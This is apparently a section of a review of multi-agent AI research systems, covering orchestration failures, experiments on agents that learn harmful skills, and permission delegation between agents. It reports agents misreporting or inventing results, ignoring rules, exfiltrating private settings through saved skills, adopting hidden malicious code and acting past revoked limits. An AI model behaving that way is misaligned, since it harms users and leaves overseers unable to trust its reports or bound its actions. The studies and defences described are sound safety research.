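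Finding the responsible step is difficult because wrong runs often finish without any error message, as *MAESTRO* (2026) reports. Its tests showed that language models can give different causes for the same failure, even when given the same answer and definitions. Automatic labels of failure causes therefore need some human checking, including those in the larger Cemri collection, which a language model assigned.

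*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures that an orchestrator might easily mistake for success, because the final answer would have looked more certain than the evidence allowed. In one, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's answers until the minority with the right answer gave in.

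### AgentCo-Op: joining agents that don't fit together

Some failures between agents come from incompatibilities. For example, one agent returns a paragraph where the next expects a table, or the two need different versions of the same software. *AGENTCO-OP* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) describes a system that builds workflows from agents that different groups developed separately.

The user supplies a task and, optionally, links to the agents' code. AgentCo-Op looks for other relevant tools and instructions and plans a workflow. It puts each outside agent in its own container so their software can't conflict. The agents exchange typed artifacts, which are files or records with a fixed structure. A gene list, for example, might need a column of gene names and a column of scores. A program can reject a list that lacks either column before the next agent uses it.

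In the main example, the agents investigated whether one type of cell in the developing human heart behaves differently near the atrioventricular node, which relays the heartbeat, than elsewhere in the atria. One agent, TissueAgent, compared gene activity in the two places. A "broker" checked the resulting genes and put them into the agreed format for a second agent, GeneAgent, which interpreted them. An "integrator" then combined the evidence into a report.

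A reviewer agent monitors logs, intermediate files, tool errors and costs. If something fails, AgentCo-Op changes only the part of the workflow that seems responsible, such as one agent's instructions or the link between two agents. It stops when the checks pass or when it reaches a limit on cost or attempts.

Shen and colleagues also tested the system on six standard question sets in coding, mathematics and reading. It had the best average score, came first on four of the six and cost less per task than the other multi-agent systems. All the systems in the matched comparison used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so these scores are weak evidence of how much a stronger model would gain. They also can't validate the biological result, because a list of genes can have several plausible interpretations and no answer key.

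A typed artifact could have prevented the temperature mistake if it had required a unit beside every number. The literature service would have had to write "K" or "°C", and a simple program could have converted the value. But if the service had written "°C" next to a figure in kelvin, the artifact would have been valid and the strength still wrong. Types make assumptions easier to check by requiring agents to state them, but someone still has to check that the stated assumptions are correct.

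Repair would also be harder across organisations. AgentCo-Op can alter its own copy of an outside agent's container, but an OpenAaaS orchestrator has no such access to the industrial laboratory's agent. It could only rephrase the request, try another provider or ask the laboratory for help.

### A coordinator that ran a psychology study

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, put an orchestrator in charge of complete studies, including experiments with people. This "master agent" directed other orchestrators that handled design, data analysis, figures and writing, each of which could create sub-agents. Each orchestrator checked the work of the agents below it. It revised the plan if a check failed or progress became too small, and stopped when the work passed or it reached a preset limit.

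The system ran an online experiment with 288 participants and produced three papers. People had chosen the field and provided established tests of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The first study collected new data, and the other two used the same data to address different questions. Each study took an average of 17 hours of computing and cost about $114. Paying the participants cost about another $4,500 in total.

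Carrying a study from hypothesis to manuscript is a considerable technical achievement. Most of the authors work for Explore Science, which owns the system. They compare its theoretical reasoning and rigour to an experienced researcher's, though they acknowledge weaknesses in interpreting theory.

All three studies found little or no relationship between the abilities or effects they compared. This may be correct, but such results are hard to verify. The first study attributed its finding to the "reliability paradox". A test that affects nearly everyone in the same way is good for showing that an effect exists but poor for ranking people, so two such tests may not correlate even if the underlying abilities are related. An orchestrator can confirm that the participants finished the tests and that the code ran, but it would need to understand the field to decide whether the abilities are unrelated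 or the tests failed to detect a relationship.

### Two papers, judged by the people who knew the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a stricter way to grade such work. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each question to an agent that had no access to the findings. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's input data have changed from what was expected.

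Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate funds for computing, and sub-agents to share the work. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People intervened to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

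The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. The agent with the data question tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

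The orchestrating agents did well on one kind of check. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a sub-agent invented or misreported a result, and the orchestrator caught all five. It had been explicitly told to double-check, and it could compare a claim with the experiment's output. Five out of five is encouraging but weak evidence, because an orchestrator that caught only 55% of errors would still catch all five about one time in twenty. The count also excludes any misreports the researchers missed.

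The agents also had help judging the research. A sub-agent that saw only the finished paper reviewed it as a conference referee would, and outside AI tools gave further opinions. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the sub-agent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but mixed the serious ones with many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but didn't reconsider the approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

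The sub-agent's perfect score may overstate its ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored the same. Testing whether it can recognise good research would require giving it good papers to review.

Long runs caused additional problems. The agents initially acknowledged the rules about exploration time but then ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the length limit. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could start sub-agents with no memory of a failing approach, but rarely used them to start over.

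A second run of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex program, failed in similar ways, although that agent found more realistic data. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw was to blame. But the evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. They released the reviews so that others can check the judgement.

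### Checks that need an expert

An orchestrator's checks work best when it can compare a result with something definite. In the alloy search, it could confirm that every composition contains titanium, that a quoted strength appears in the cited paper, and that the simulation used the right temperature. It could also repeat a calculation or ask a second provider. The five misreports were errors that could be checked this way.

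Suppose instead that the orchestrator reports that no alloy in the family is both strong and ductile at 1,000 °C. Even if the citations, code and numbers are all correct, a metallurgist might object that the search left out a promising heat treatment, that the simulation predicts brittleness poorly for these metals, or that the part needs less ductility than the filter required. These are faults in the choice of evidence, and checking each step would not reveal them. A long record of passed checks could even make matters worse by persuading the researcher to trust the conclusion.

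The opening calculation also fails here, because catching half of the errors only helps if the service can correct them. The agents in the two research projects repeatedly received fair criticism but kept the same approach when they retried. Retrying helps with a crashed job or a careless mistake but is nearly useless when the plan is bad.

Expert review is probably most useful early in work like this. The orchestrator that stopped exploring after five hours spent the remaining days strengthening a paper whose premise the reviewer would reject. If an expert had checked the choice of data on the first afternoon, the agent could have changed course with little work lost. Wehr and colleagues' system lets researchers step in at any stage, but nobody has yet compared early expert review with late review. In the alloy search, early review would mean showing the researcher the literature summary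 and the proposed filter before the orchestrator pays for any simulations.

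## Skill-library experiments: how learned procedures carry harm forward

An expert who reviews the plan for one alloy search protects that search. But the orchestrator may save the screening procedure and reuse it in a later session, where any fault the expert missed will recur and nobody will remember how the procedure was made. Developers call such a saved procedure a skill, and an agent's collection of skills its skill library.

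Since 2025, several experiments have measured how agents behave after they accumulate skills, memories and tools. Most tested single agents on everyday computer work, with no outside providers. They therefore provide evidence about persistence and self-improvement, but little about hierarchy or separate organisations.

### What a system can change about itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts of an agent that can change as it works:

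- The model changes when the agent trains it further, which alters its parameters (the numbers that determine its output).
- The memory holds records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them.
- The tools are programs that the agent writes or downloads.
- The workflow is the order of the steps and the way agents divide them.

Skills fall between memory and tools, because a skill file can contain written instructions, a program or both.

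In the study's notation, θ stands for all four parts. After a task, an update rule *f* produces a new version, θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*), where τ is the record of the task and *r* is the feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. Designers choose *f* to improve performance. If the feedback doesn't measure safety, nothing in the rule preserves safety. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for updates that lead to unintended and harmful behaviour.

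They tested three of the four parts with the same 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | How it changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small coding model trained on problems it had set itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | An optimiser revised a coding workflow over 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% |

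None of this learning was meant to teach anything harmful. The workflow result is the easiest to explain. The optimised workflow generated three answers and selected one, tending to favour detail. That preference is reasonable for an ordinary programming problem, but the most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most dangerous.

The memory result is probably the most relevant to research agents, because saving lessons takes few resources and no training. The agent's completion rate for malicious requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it completed fewer than half of the requests it had stopped refusing. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

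To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second looked similar but involved a risk that the tool might not handle. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. (The paper's introduction puts this at over 76%, but that is the rate for the worst of the eight.) In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool worked as written but left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. A screening script written for cast alloys could fail on printed ones in the same way.

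The self-trained models became less safe gradually, but a simulated customer-service agent with a memory declined suddenly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. It then granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

### The same tests on newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The memory test has 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent receives a history in which a shortcut earned good feedback, and then a new request.

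Without the history, the models almost never responded unsafely outside sales. With it, 10 of the 11 responded unsafely in at least 90% of the customer-service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, while GPT-5.2 gave none in finance but failed every case in sales and customer service. So the weakness isn't inevitable, but a good result in one field is weak evidence of safety in another. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the test measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often ordinary work produces one.

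A written safety reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but had no effect on its responses in customer service. In customer service, the ten vulnerable models still failed in 70% to 100% of cases.

In the tool tests, reusing a self-made tool led to an unsafe outcome in 24% to 56% of cases. Downloaded code was worse, with models adopting hidden malicious code from a public repository 82% to 95% of the time. In this case, the effect of a warning varied widely between models. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 95.0% to 2.7%, but Kimi K2's only from 88.2% to 86.8%. A provider that relies on such a warning would need to retest it with every change of model.

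Liu and colleagues also report a case where self-modification did no damage. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where each could rewrite the file that holds its core instructions. They then gave the file that one agent had rewritten to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. All four models resisted at least as well as before. The weakest model fell for ten of the 30 attacks, down from 16.

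This is probably because Moltbook was full of posts about security, so the agents had picked up good habits. Three of the four models benefited from the file even though they had not written it. Learned instructions can evidently pass between models, and there is no obvious reason why harmful ones could not.

### Three gates between a bad task and later harm

Lost refusals matter when somebody makes a harmful request. A research group faces another danger, which is that an agent learns something harmful from one task and then applies it to an innocent one. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, call this skill misevolution and break it into three steps, or "gates":

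1. Authoring: the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. Retrieval: a later task retrieves that skill.
3. Execution: the agent follows the skill and causes harm.

In one example, Claude Code receives a malicious task to write an automation script that also sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, in a new session, a user asks only for the usual scripts for a fresh copy of a project. Without a skill library, the agent writes harmless scripts, but with one it retrieves the saved method and sends the private settings out. It also completes the requested job, so the user has little reason to look further.

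Mao and colleagues built a set of tasks, SkillMisevo-Bench, to measure how often this happens. It has 25 episodes, each with seven blocks of three tasks. Blocks 1, 3 and 5 contain malicious tasks, and blocks 2, 4 and 6 contain related but harmless ones. The agent updates its library after each of these six blocks. The seventh block is a new session with harmless tasks and no further updates.

A test environment called SkillMisevo-Gym runs the episodes. Every task starts in a new container with a new conversation. When the task ends, the environment keeps only the skill library and discards all files, running programs and chat history. The researchers also run the same 21 tasks with an empty library that never changes. An episode counts as skill misevolution if the final library holds an unsafe skill, the new session retrieves it, and the agent then does harm that it doesn't do with the empty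 library.

The malicious tasks follow three patterns. In some episodes, an unsafe procedure gets a routine label such as "monitoring". In others, the agent keeps a useful piece of automation but drops the limit on which data it may touch. In the rest, it saves a whole chain of steps when later tasks need only the safe part. In the alloy search, for example, an agent that once collected results, summarised them and uploaded them to an outside server might save all three steps as "prepare a summary".

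### What the 21 combinations did

Mao and colleagues paired four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes) with five published methods for learning skills. Hermes also has its own built-in method, which brings the total to 21 combinations.

All 21 wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved one and 15 caused harm, or 14 according to a second judge model. On average, 13.1% of the harmless new-session tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious blocks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious blocks.

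In 15 of the 21 combinations, learning also raised the agents' success on the harmless tasks between the malicious blocks, but in 17 it raised the share of malicious tasks they completed. Of the 15 combinations that carried harm into the new session, 12 also finished more of that session's work than the same agent did without learning. A laboratory that tracked only completed jobs would have counted those 12 as improvements.

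The number of unsafe skills in a library was a poor predictor of harm. The learning method SkillOpt produced unsafe skills on every agent but caused no harm in any new session. On OpenClaw, its unsafe skills were unusually general, but no new-session task retrieved them. EvoSkill caused harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks across all four agents. For another method, AutoSkill, the rate ranged from 14.7% on OpenClaw to 29.3% on Codex, so a method that one institution has tested with its own agent could behave differently at an institution that uses another agent.

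The record of which skills an agent retrieved also has gaps. With AutoSkill on Codex, 22 of the 75 new-session tasks ended in harm, but the log lists an unsafe skill for only 18, so at least four harmful tasks had no unsafe skill on record. The agent may have picked up the procedure some other way, or the judge may have rated a harmful skill as safe.

To test how many malicious tasks it takes to cause harm, Mao and colleagues stopped the learning early in two combinations and ran the new session at that point. Average harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine. This suggests that the first few tasks cause most of the increase, but the 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where agents with empty libraries did almost no harm. One of the two combinations, Claude Code with AutoSkill, also scored 34.7% here after all nine tasks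 but 16.0% in the main table. The increase is believable, but its size is uncertain.

Harmless tasks didn't remove the unsafe skills. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in the same update caused almost the same amount of harm as keeping them apart.

### How much of the result comes from the design

In this experiment, completing a malicious request counted as a success for the learning methods. SkillsVote learns from successes, so it could save a harmful procedure because it had worked. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated a refusal as a problem to fix. On Hermes, EvoSkill raised the share of malicious tasks completed from 43.6% to 83.6%.

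It's fair to object that this scoring partly determines the result, since a method penalized for harm would presumably have learned less of it. But a computing centre whose agent learns from whether jobs finish uses much the same rule, and the centre may not have considered that the agent could unlearn refusals. The scoring doesn't fully explain the result either, because AutoSkill learns from every session, whether or not it succeeded, and still carried harm forward on all four agents.

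All four agents also ran on one language model, MiniMax-M2.7. Even without learning, they completed 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks, depending on the agent program. A model that refused nearly all of them would have had fewer harmful successes to save. The experiment compares agent programs and learning methods well, but it can't show how a more cautious model would behave.

Half of the tasks that the agents learned from were malicious, far more than a research service would normally receive. Mao and colleagues also chose their three patterns through an automated search for cases in which harm carries over, which is a sensible way to test for a specific fault. The 13.1% rate therefore applies to agents under deliberate attack and isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

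The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence about contaminated experience than about agents that drift on their own. Its closest test of drift is the comparison with only harmless tasks. Hermes's built-in method did worst there, causing harm in four of 75 new-session tasks, a number small enough that a few misjudged runs could account for it. The evidence for drift comes from Shao and colleagues, whose coding agent became less likely to refuse after only ordinary software repair, but they tested it with malicious requests. Whether harmless experience often leads to harm on harmless tasks is still an open question, and it may be the one that matters most for a well-run laboratory.

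### Checking skills twice

Mao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeEvolve that wraps around an existing learning method. It acts when the agent writes a skill and again when the agent retrieves one for a later task.

When the learning method proposes a skill, a critic (a language model with special instructions) reads it along with the history of earlier versions. The critic gives the skill a risk score between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second model may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but it may not add anything. If the edited skill still loads and has a lower risk score, it replaces the original. If two attempts fail, the original goes into the library with the critic's findings attached, so no skill is blocked at this stage.

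When SafeEvolve retrieves skills, it ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk. Suppose one screening skill has a usefulness of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5, and another has 0.6 and 0.1. They score 0.3 and 0.5, so the less useful but safer skill ranks first. If a task ends in harm, every skill retrieved for it gets a mark. SafeEvolve withdraws a skill after two marks, or once its risk reaches 0.6.

The researchers tested this on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill, for a total of 150 new-session tasks. The table also includes two existing security tools for OpenClaw and a control that managed the library by usefulness, without considering safety.

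| Defence | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness-only control | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut the number of tasks with harmful outcomes from 32 to 6, but the agents completed only 61 tasks instead of 80. Some skills combine a useful procedure with an unsafe step, and removing the step can break the rest of the skill. To avoid this, a variant called SafeEvolve-UP tests a repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. If the repair makes the skill less useful, the original is kept or put in a reversible quarantine. With this variant, the agents completed 78 tasks, and there were 8 harmful outcomes.

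The comparison with SecureClaw weakens the case for the new method. SecureClaw allowed seven harmful outcomes, one more than SafeEvolve, and its agents completed 90 tasks. It did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is that the new session retrieved far fewer unsafe skills. That could matter more in a library that lasts for years, since each retrieval is another chance for harm, but the experiment didn't run long enough to show it. Surprisingly, the usefulness-only control prevented more than half of the harm without checking for danger, so part of the benefit seems to come from removing bad skills of any kind.

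Language models judged the outcomes, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. Three people checked a sample of 450 runs, and the main judge agreed with their majority verdict 93.3% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. That agreement is high enough to trust a fall from 21.3% to 4.0%. But the published error counts imply that the judge wrongly reported harm in about 4% of the harmless runs in the sample. The error rate on routine tasks is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included borderline cases, but the results still can't establish which of the safest defences was best.

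The part of SafeEvolve that withdraws skills worked as intended. Once a skill had two marks against it, agents did not retrieve it in any later task. With withdrawal switched off, agents later retrieved 144 of the 150 skills that had reached two marks. A warning on a skill apparently does very little unless something stops agents from using it.

SafeEvolve depends on a person or program noticing the harm. In the experiment, a model judged every task soon after it ended. If a wrong screening procedure leads to an alloy that cracks two years later, the skill will have received no marks in the meantime.

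### If several providers shared a library

Each agent in these skill experiments had a private library. A shared library would be a natural next step for networks such as OpenAaaS and platforms such as SciMaster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that some systems already share skills across users and warns that a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads, whereas a mistake in a single run disappears. No figures show how fast corrupted skills would spread between institutions. We can only infer what the single-agent results imply for a shared library, and the implications depend on who may write to it, who reviews it and who can recall a skill.

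Restricting who can edit the library would not be enough. The attacker in Mao and colleagues' experiment only submitted tasks, from which the learning method created harmful procedures. If the literature service in the alloy search learned from all its clients, a competitor with an ordinary client key could send requests that taught it a bad procedure, which the service would then use for the alloy researcher. A client could also cause harm without malice, by carelessly accepting the misread 1,000 kelvin and leaving behind a procedure that repeats the mistake for everyone.

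The safest rule is probably to keep lessons from one client's tasks with that client until someone approves them for others. Providers would lose some of the speed that makes learning attractive. They could limit that loss by freely sharing low-risk skills, such as how to format a query, while holding back any skill that sends data out, runs downloaded code or filters results.

Approval then needs a reviewer, and each of the obvious candidates would miss some problems. In the OpenClaw runs without a defence, the judge gave the unsafe skills an average of 3.9 out of 5 for how innocent they looked, where 4 means that only a security-minded reader would be suspicious. A metallurgist might well approve them. A security specialist would catch more of them, but would have no reason to question a temperature. SafeEvolve's critic looks for problems such as unauthorised access and data sent to untrusted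 places, so it would probably miss a wrong unit.

For catching scientific errors, a trial run like the one in SafeEvolve-UP is better than reading the skill's text. Before a screening skill enters the shared library, a provider could run it on twenty alloys whose strength at 1,000 °C is already known. This would reveal the misread figure immediately. It wouldn't work for a skill that handles something new, because there would be no known answers to check the results against.

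Reviewing every new skill could take too much time. In one episode, AutoSkill on Claude Code wrote 12 skills from 18 learning tasks, and seven of them were unsafe. At that rate, five institutions running a combined 90 tasks a day would produce 60 new skills daily, and a careful review at 15 minutes per skill would take 15 hours. People could realistically review only the few skills that somebody wanted to share, with automatic checks on the rest.

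Reviewers also need to know where a skill came from, but providers may not want to tell them. SafeEvolve's critic reads the task behind a skill and the skill's earlier versions, which helps it notice when a revision has dropped a safety check. For a skill learned from the alloy search, that history might include the researcher's unpublished compositions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an existing system that lets users share skills without sharing the raw records. This protects the researcher, but the reviewer sees only the finished procedure and not how it arose. As a compromise, the university could review the history itself and sign a statement about what it checked, though other providers would then have to trust the university's reviewers.

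Recalling a bad skill is even harder. In a deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every self-modification, numbered versions and a tested way to return to an earlier safe version. This is sound advice for a system with one owner, but if several providers' libraries synchronise automatically, a bad skill that one provider has rolled back may return from another that hasn't removed it.

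Copies also change, which makes them harder to recall. Suppose 40 groups copy the faulty screening skill. It stays the same in 25 libraries, but in the other 15 the learning method merges it with a similar skill, as AutoSkill does by default. If a recall notice gives the skill's name and version, libraries could use it to remove the 25 unchanged copies, but the wrong temperature would remain in the 15 merged skills, which have different names. To trace those, each library would have to record which skills went into every merged one and include that record whenever it shared the merged skill.

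Someone also needs the authority to issue the notice. If only the author can recall a skill, a fault may stay in use for months after the author has left the university. If any provider can, a competitor could disable a skill that other groups depend on. It would make sense to let every provider immediately suspend a skill on its own machines and send the others a warning with its evidence, but to require the agreement of a reviewer whom all of them had accepted in advance before removing the skill from the shared library. A hub could relay the warnings, since nodes in a system like OpenAaaS already contact it at short intervals. The nodes would also have to block suspended skills from running, because warnings achieved little in the experiment when withdrawal was off.

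Even a perfect recall of the skill would leave the earlier results in place. Each group would still have to find out which of its searches had used the skill, most naturally by checking the retrieval log. On Codex, checking that log would have missed at least four of the 22 harmful tasks.

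## Intelligent AI Delegation: passing limited authority down a chain

A harmful skill can do only what the agent running it has permission to do. Suppose a recall misses a skill that uploads results to an outside server. If the agent running it has no permission to send files outside the university, the upload fails. Tight permissions offer some protection against faults that nobody has found yet, as long as agents don't give each other more access than a task needs.

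In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for deciding what an agent should hand over, to whom and on what terms. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work. When an orchestrator sends a simulation to a computing centre's agent, for example, it also passes on authority to use the machines and some responsibility for the outcome. Both sides therefore need to agree on roles, limits and the purpose of the work. The researchers say current systems mostly divide work by simple rules and neglect these other parts of delegation.

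### How the task sets the terms

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven traits of a task that should affect how an agent delegates it. Four are especially useful for the alloy search. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Contextuality is how much background the provider needs and how sensitive that background is.

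Say the researcher now wants a laboratory to test real samples of her two final candidates. The four traits might lead to these terms:

| Task | Can someone check it? | Can someone undo it? | Harm from failure | Context needed | Sensible terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a melting point | Yes, in a second source | Yes | Low | Almost none | Any provider, with standing permission |
| Summarise papers on brittleness | Partly | Yes, until a filter depends on it | High | What the alloy is for | A known provider, and an expert reads the summary |
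| Simulate five compositions | Yes, by rerunning one | Yes, apart from the lost computing time | Moderate | Unpublished compositions | A provider under contract, with a limit on hours |
| Break the only samples of two alloys | Partly | No | High | Compositions and purpose | A person approves the plan, and the orchestrator follows each test |

Tomašev and colleagues set a "complexity floor", below which an agent does the task without negotiation because arranging the delegation could take more effort than the task is worth. The melting-point query falls below this floor.

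### From a divided task to an accepted result

Under "contract-first decomposition", an orchestrator delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, it splits the task again until each piece matches an available check. It could delegate "simulate this composition at 1,000 °C and return the log", but would have to split "find a better alloy". The method suits simulations much better than scientific judgement, because checks on single pieces can't show that the family of alloys was badly chosen. Tomašev and colleagues accept that open-ended research needs either highly trusted providers or expensive oversight, and would reserve some steps for people.

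The orchestrator would choose a provider by advertising the task in a market where agents and people bid for it. It would weigh cost, speed, quality, privacy and risk, then agree a contract that covers progress reports and compensation for cancelled work. A market needs several sellers, but only one laboratory may own the alloy table. Reputations can also mislead, because a provider can improve its score by taking only easy jobs. A laboratory with 99 successes in 100 room-temperature tests may be a worse choice than one with 18 in 20 at 1,000 °C. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest signed credentials for particular skills as an alternative to a single score.

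An agent's permissions depend on the stakes. It can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it gets access only for the length of the task, sometimes after a person approves. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its access all the way down the chain. An attacker could exploit this by making false complaints against a rival, which the framework lists as a threat. A few such complaints might halt an honest laboratory's work.

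The contract also sets how closely the orchestrator monitors the work. Checking only the final result is easier, but following each step suits long or critical tasks. A provider with trade secrets may refuse to reveal its steps, but it could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran an agreed computation correctly. Such a proof would not have caught the misread 1,000 kelvin, because a service can run a computation correctly on a wrong temperature. If the provider uses a subcontractor, the orchestrator usually can't monitor the subcontractor directly. The provider sends a signed report on the subcontractor's work, and the orchestrator has to trust the provider's monitoring.

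When the result arrives, the orchestrator can check it directly, pay an auditor, require a proof or have several agents vote. Voting is less reliable if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest listing the required evidence in the A2A task itself. A provider that couldn't supply the evidence would then decline before starting, and a task marked "completed" would come with that evidence.

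### Each grant must fit inside the last

When an agent delegates, it may pass on only the authority that the subtask needs, and never any that it lacks itself. If *A* is the set of actions that each party may take, then:

*A*<sub>service</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>orchestrator</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>researcher</sub>

The testing laboratory has a machine that heats a sample and pulls it until it breaks. An agent at the laboratory, called the instrument service, plans and runs the tests. The researcher grants part of her access to the orchestrator, which grants part of that access to the instrument service.

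| Limit | Researcher | Orchestrator | Instrument service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | All three at the laboratory | The heated pulling machine | The heated pulling machine |
| Time | 100 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| Samples | All her group's alloys | Eight listed alloys | Two of the eight |
| Expiry | 31 December | 30 June | 20 June |
| Further delegation | Yes | One level | None |

The rule applies to every row. A grant of only five hours would still break it if it ran into July, after the orchestrator's own access had expired. Narrowing the grants also limits the damage from a break-in. Someone who took over the instrument service could waste 16 hours and ruin the samples of two alloys, but couldn't use the grant to reach the other six.

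Software can enforce the rule with capability tokens, which are unforgeable digital permits for specific actions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn. Tomašev and colleagues only sketch such a token for agents, but Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built one that works with MCP and A2A. The researcher's system would sign the token's first block, which sets the widest limits. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with its own limits and its reason for delegating. The service at the end of the chain verifies every block before it acts.

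Prakash's software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a grant and all 600 attempts in a broader test of six attacks, such as forging a token or reusing an expired one. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks but missed a chain that was too long and a delegation with no stated reason. Prakash chose the attacks himself and ran each 100 times, so the 600 rejections are closer to six results. They are good evidence that the code enforces its own rules, but weak evidence that it would stop attacks he didn't think of.

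Even a perfect subset check doesn't limit the total hours granted. If the orchestrator has 20 hours and gives 16 to the instrument service and 16 to a second machine's service, each grant is within the limit, but together they allow 32. Prakash's tokens have this gap because each budget limits only one token, and other software has to track the spending. For instrument time, the university or the laboratory would need to keep a running balance and reserve hours from it before each test.

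### When the limit changes during the task

Each test takes two hours, so the service's 16 hours cover eight tests. The service checks its token on Monday and starts work. By Wednesday it has finished three tests and used six hours. The researcher then learns that a colleague needs the machine, and she cuts the approved time from 20 hours to 10.

If the service checks its authority only at the start, it runs the remaining five tests and uses 16 hours, six more than she now allows. The token's signatures are valid, but it records what she approved on Monday. If the service looks up the current limit before each test, it runs two more and stops at ten hours.

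Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, give a similar hypothetical example. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent has checked its authority only once, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could probably reverse a deal made within one company, but a seller at another company may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Booking instrument time can create the same kind of unauthorised commitment, since a laboratory that reserved 16 hours may have turned other customers away.

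To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action and interrupting working agents when permissions change. Before a binding deal, both agents would exchange a structured statement of its terms, and a cooling-off period would give people time to cancel. If someone shuts down the orchestrator, the shutdown signal should also reach its sub-agents, and each sub-agent needs a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

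How a system stores limits affects whether lowering one takes effect. *AgentCap* (2026) describes software that rechecks every link in the chain for revocation each time. But the software compares each grant with a copy of the parent's limits made at delegation. Cutting the orchestrator's 20 hours to 10 would therefore seem to leave the service's 16 hours intact. To be safe, the researcher would have to revoke the old grant and issue a new one. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to a revocation system. With such tokens, the new limit would apply at the next renewal, but a two-hour test would outlast its token.

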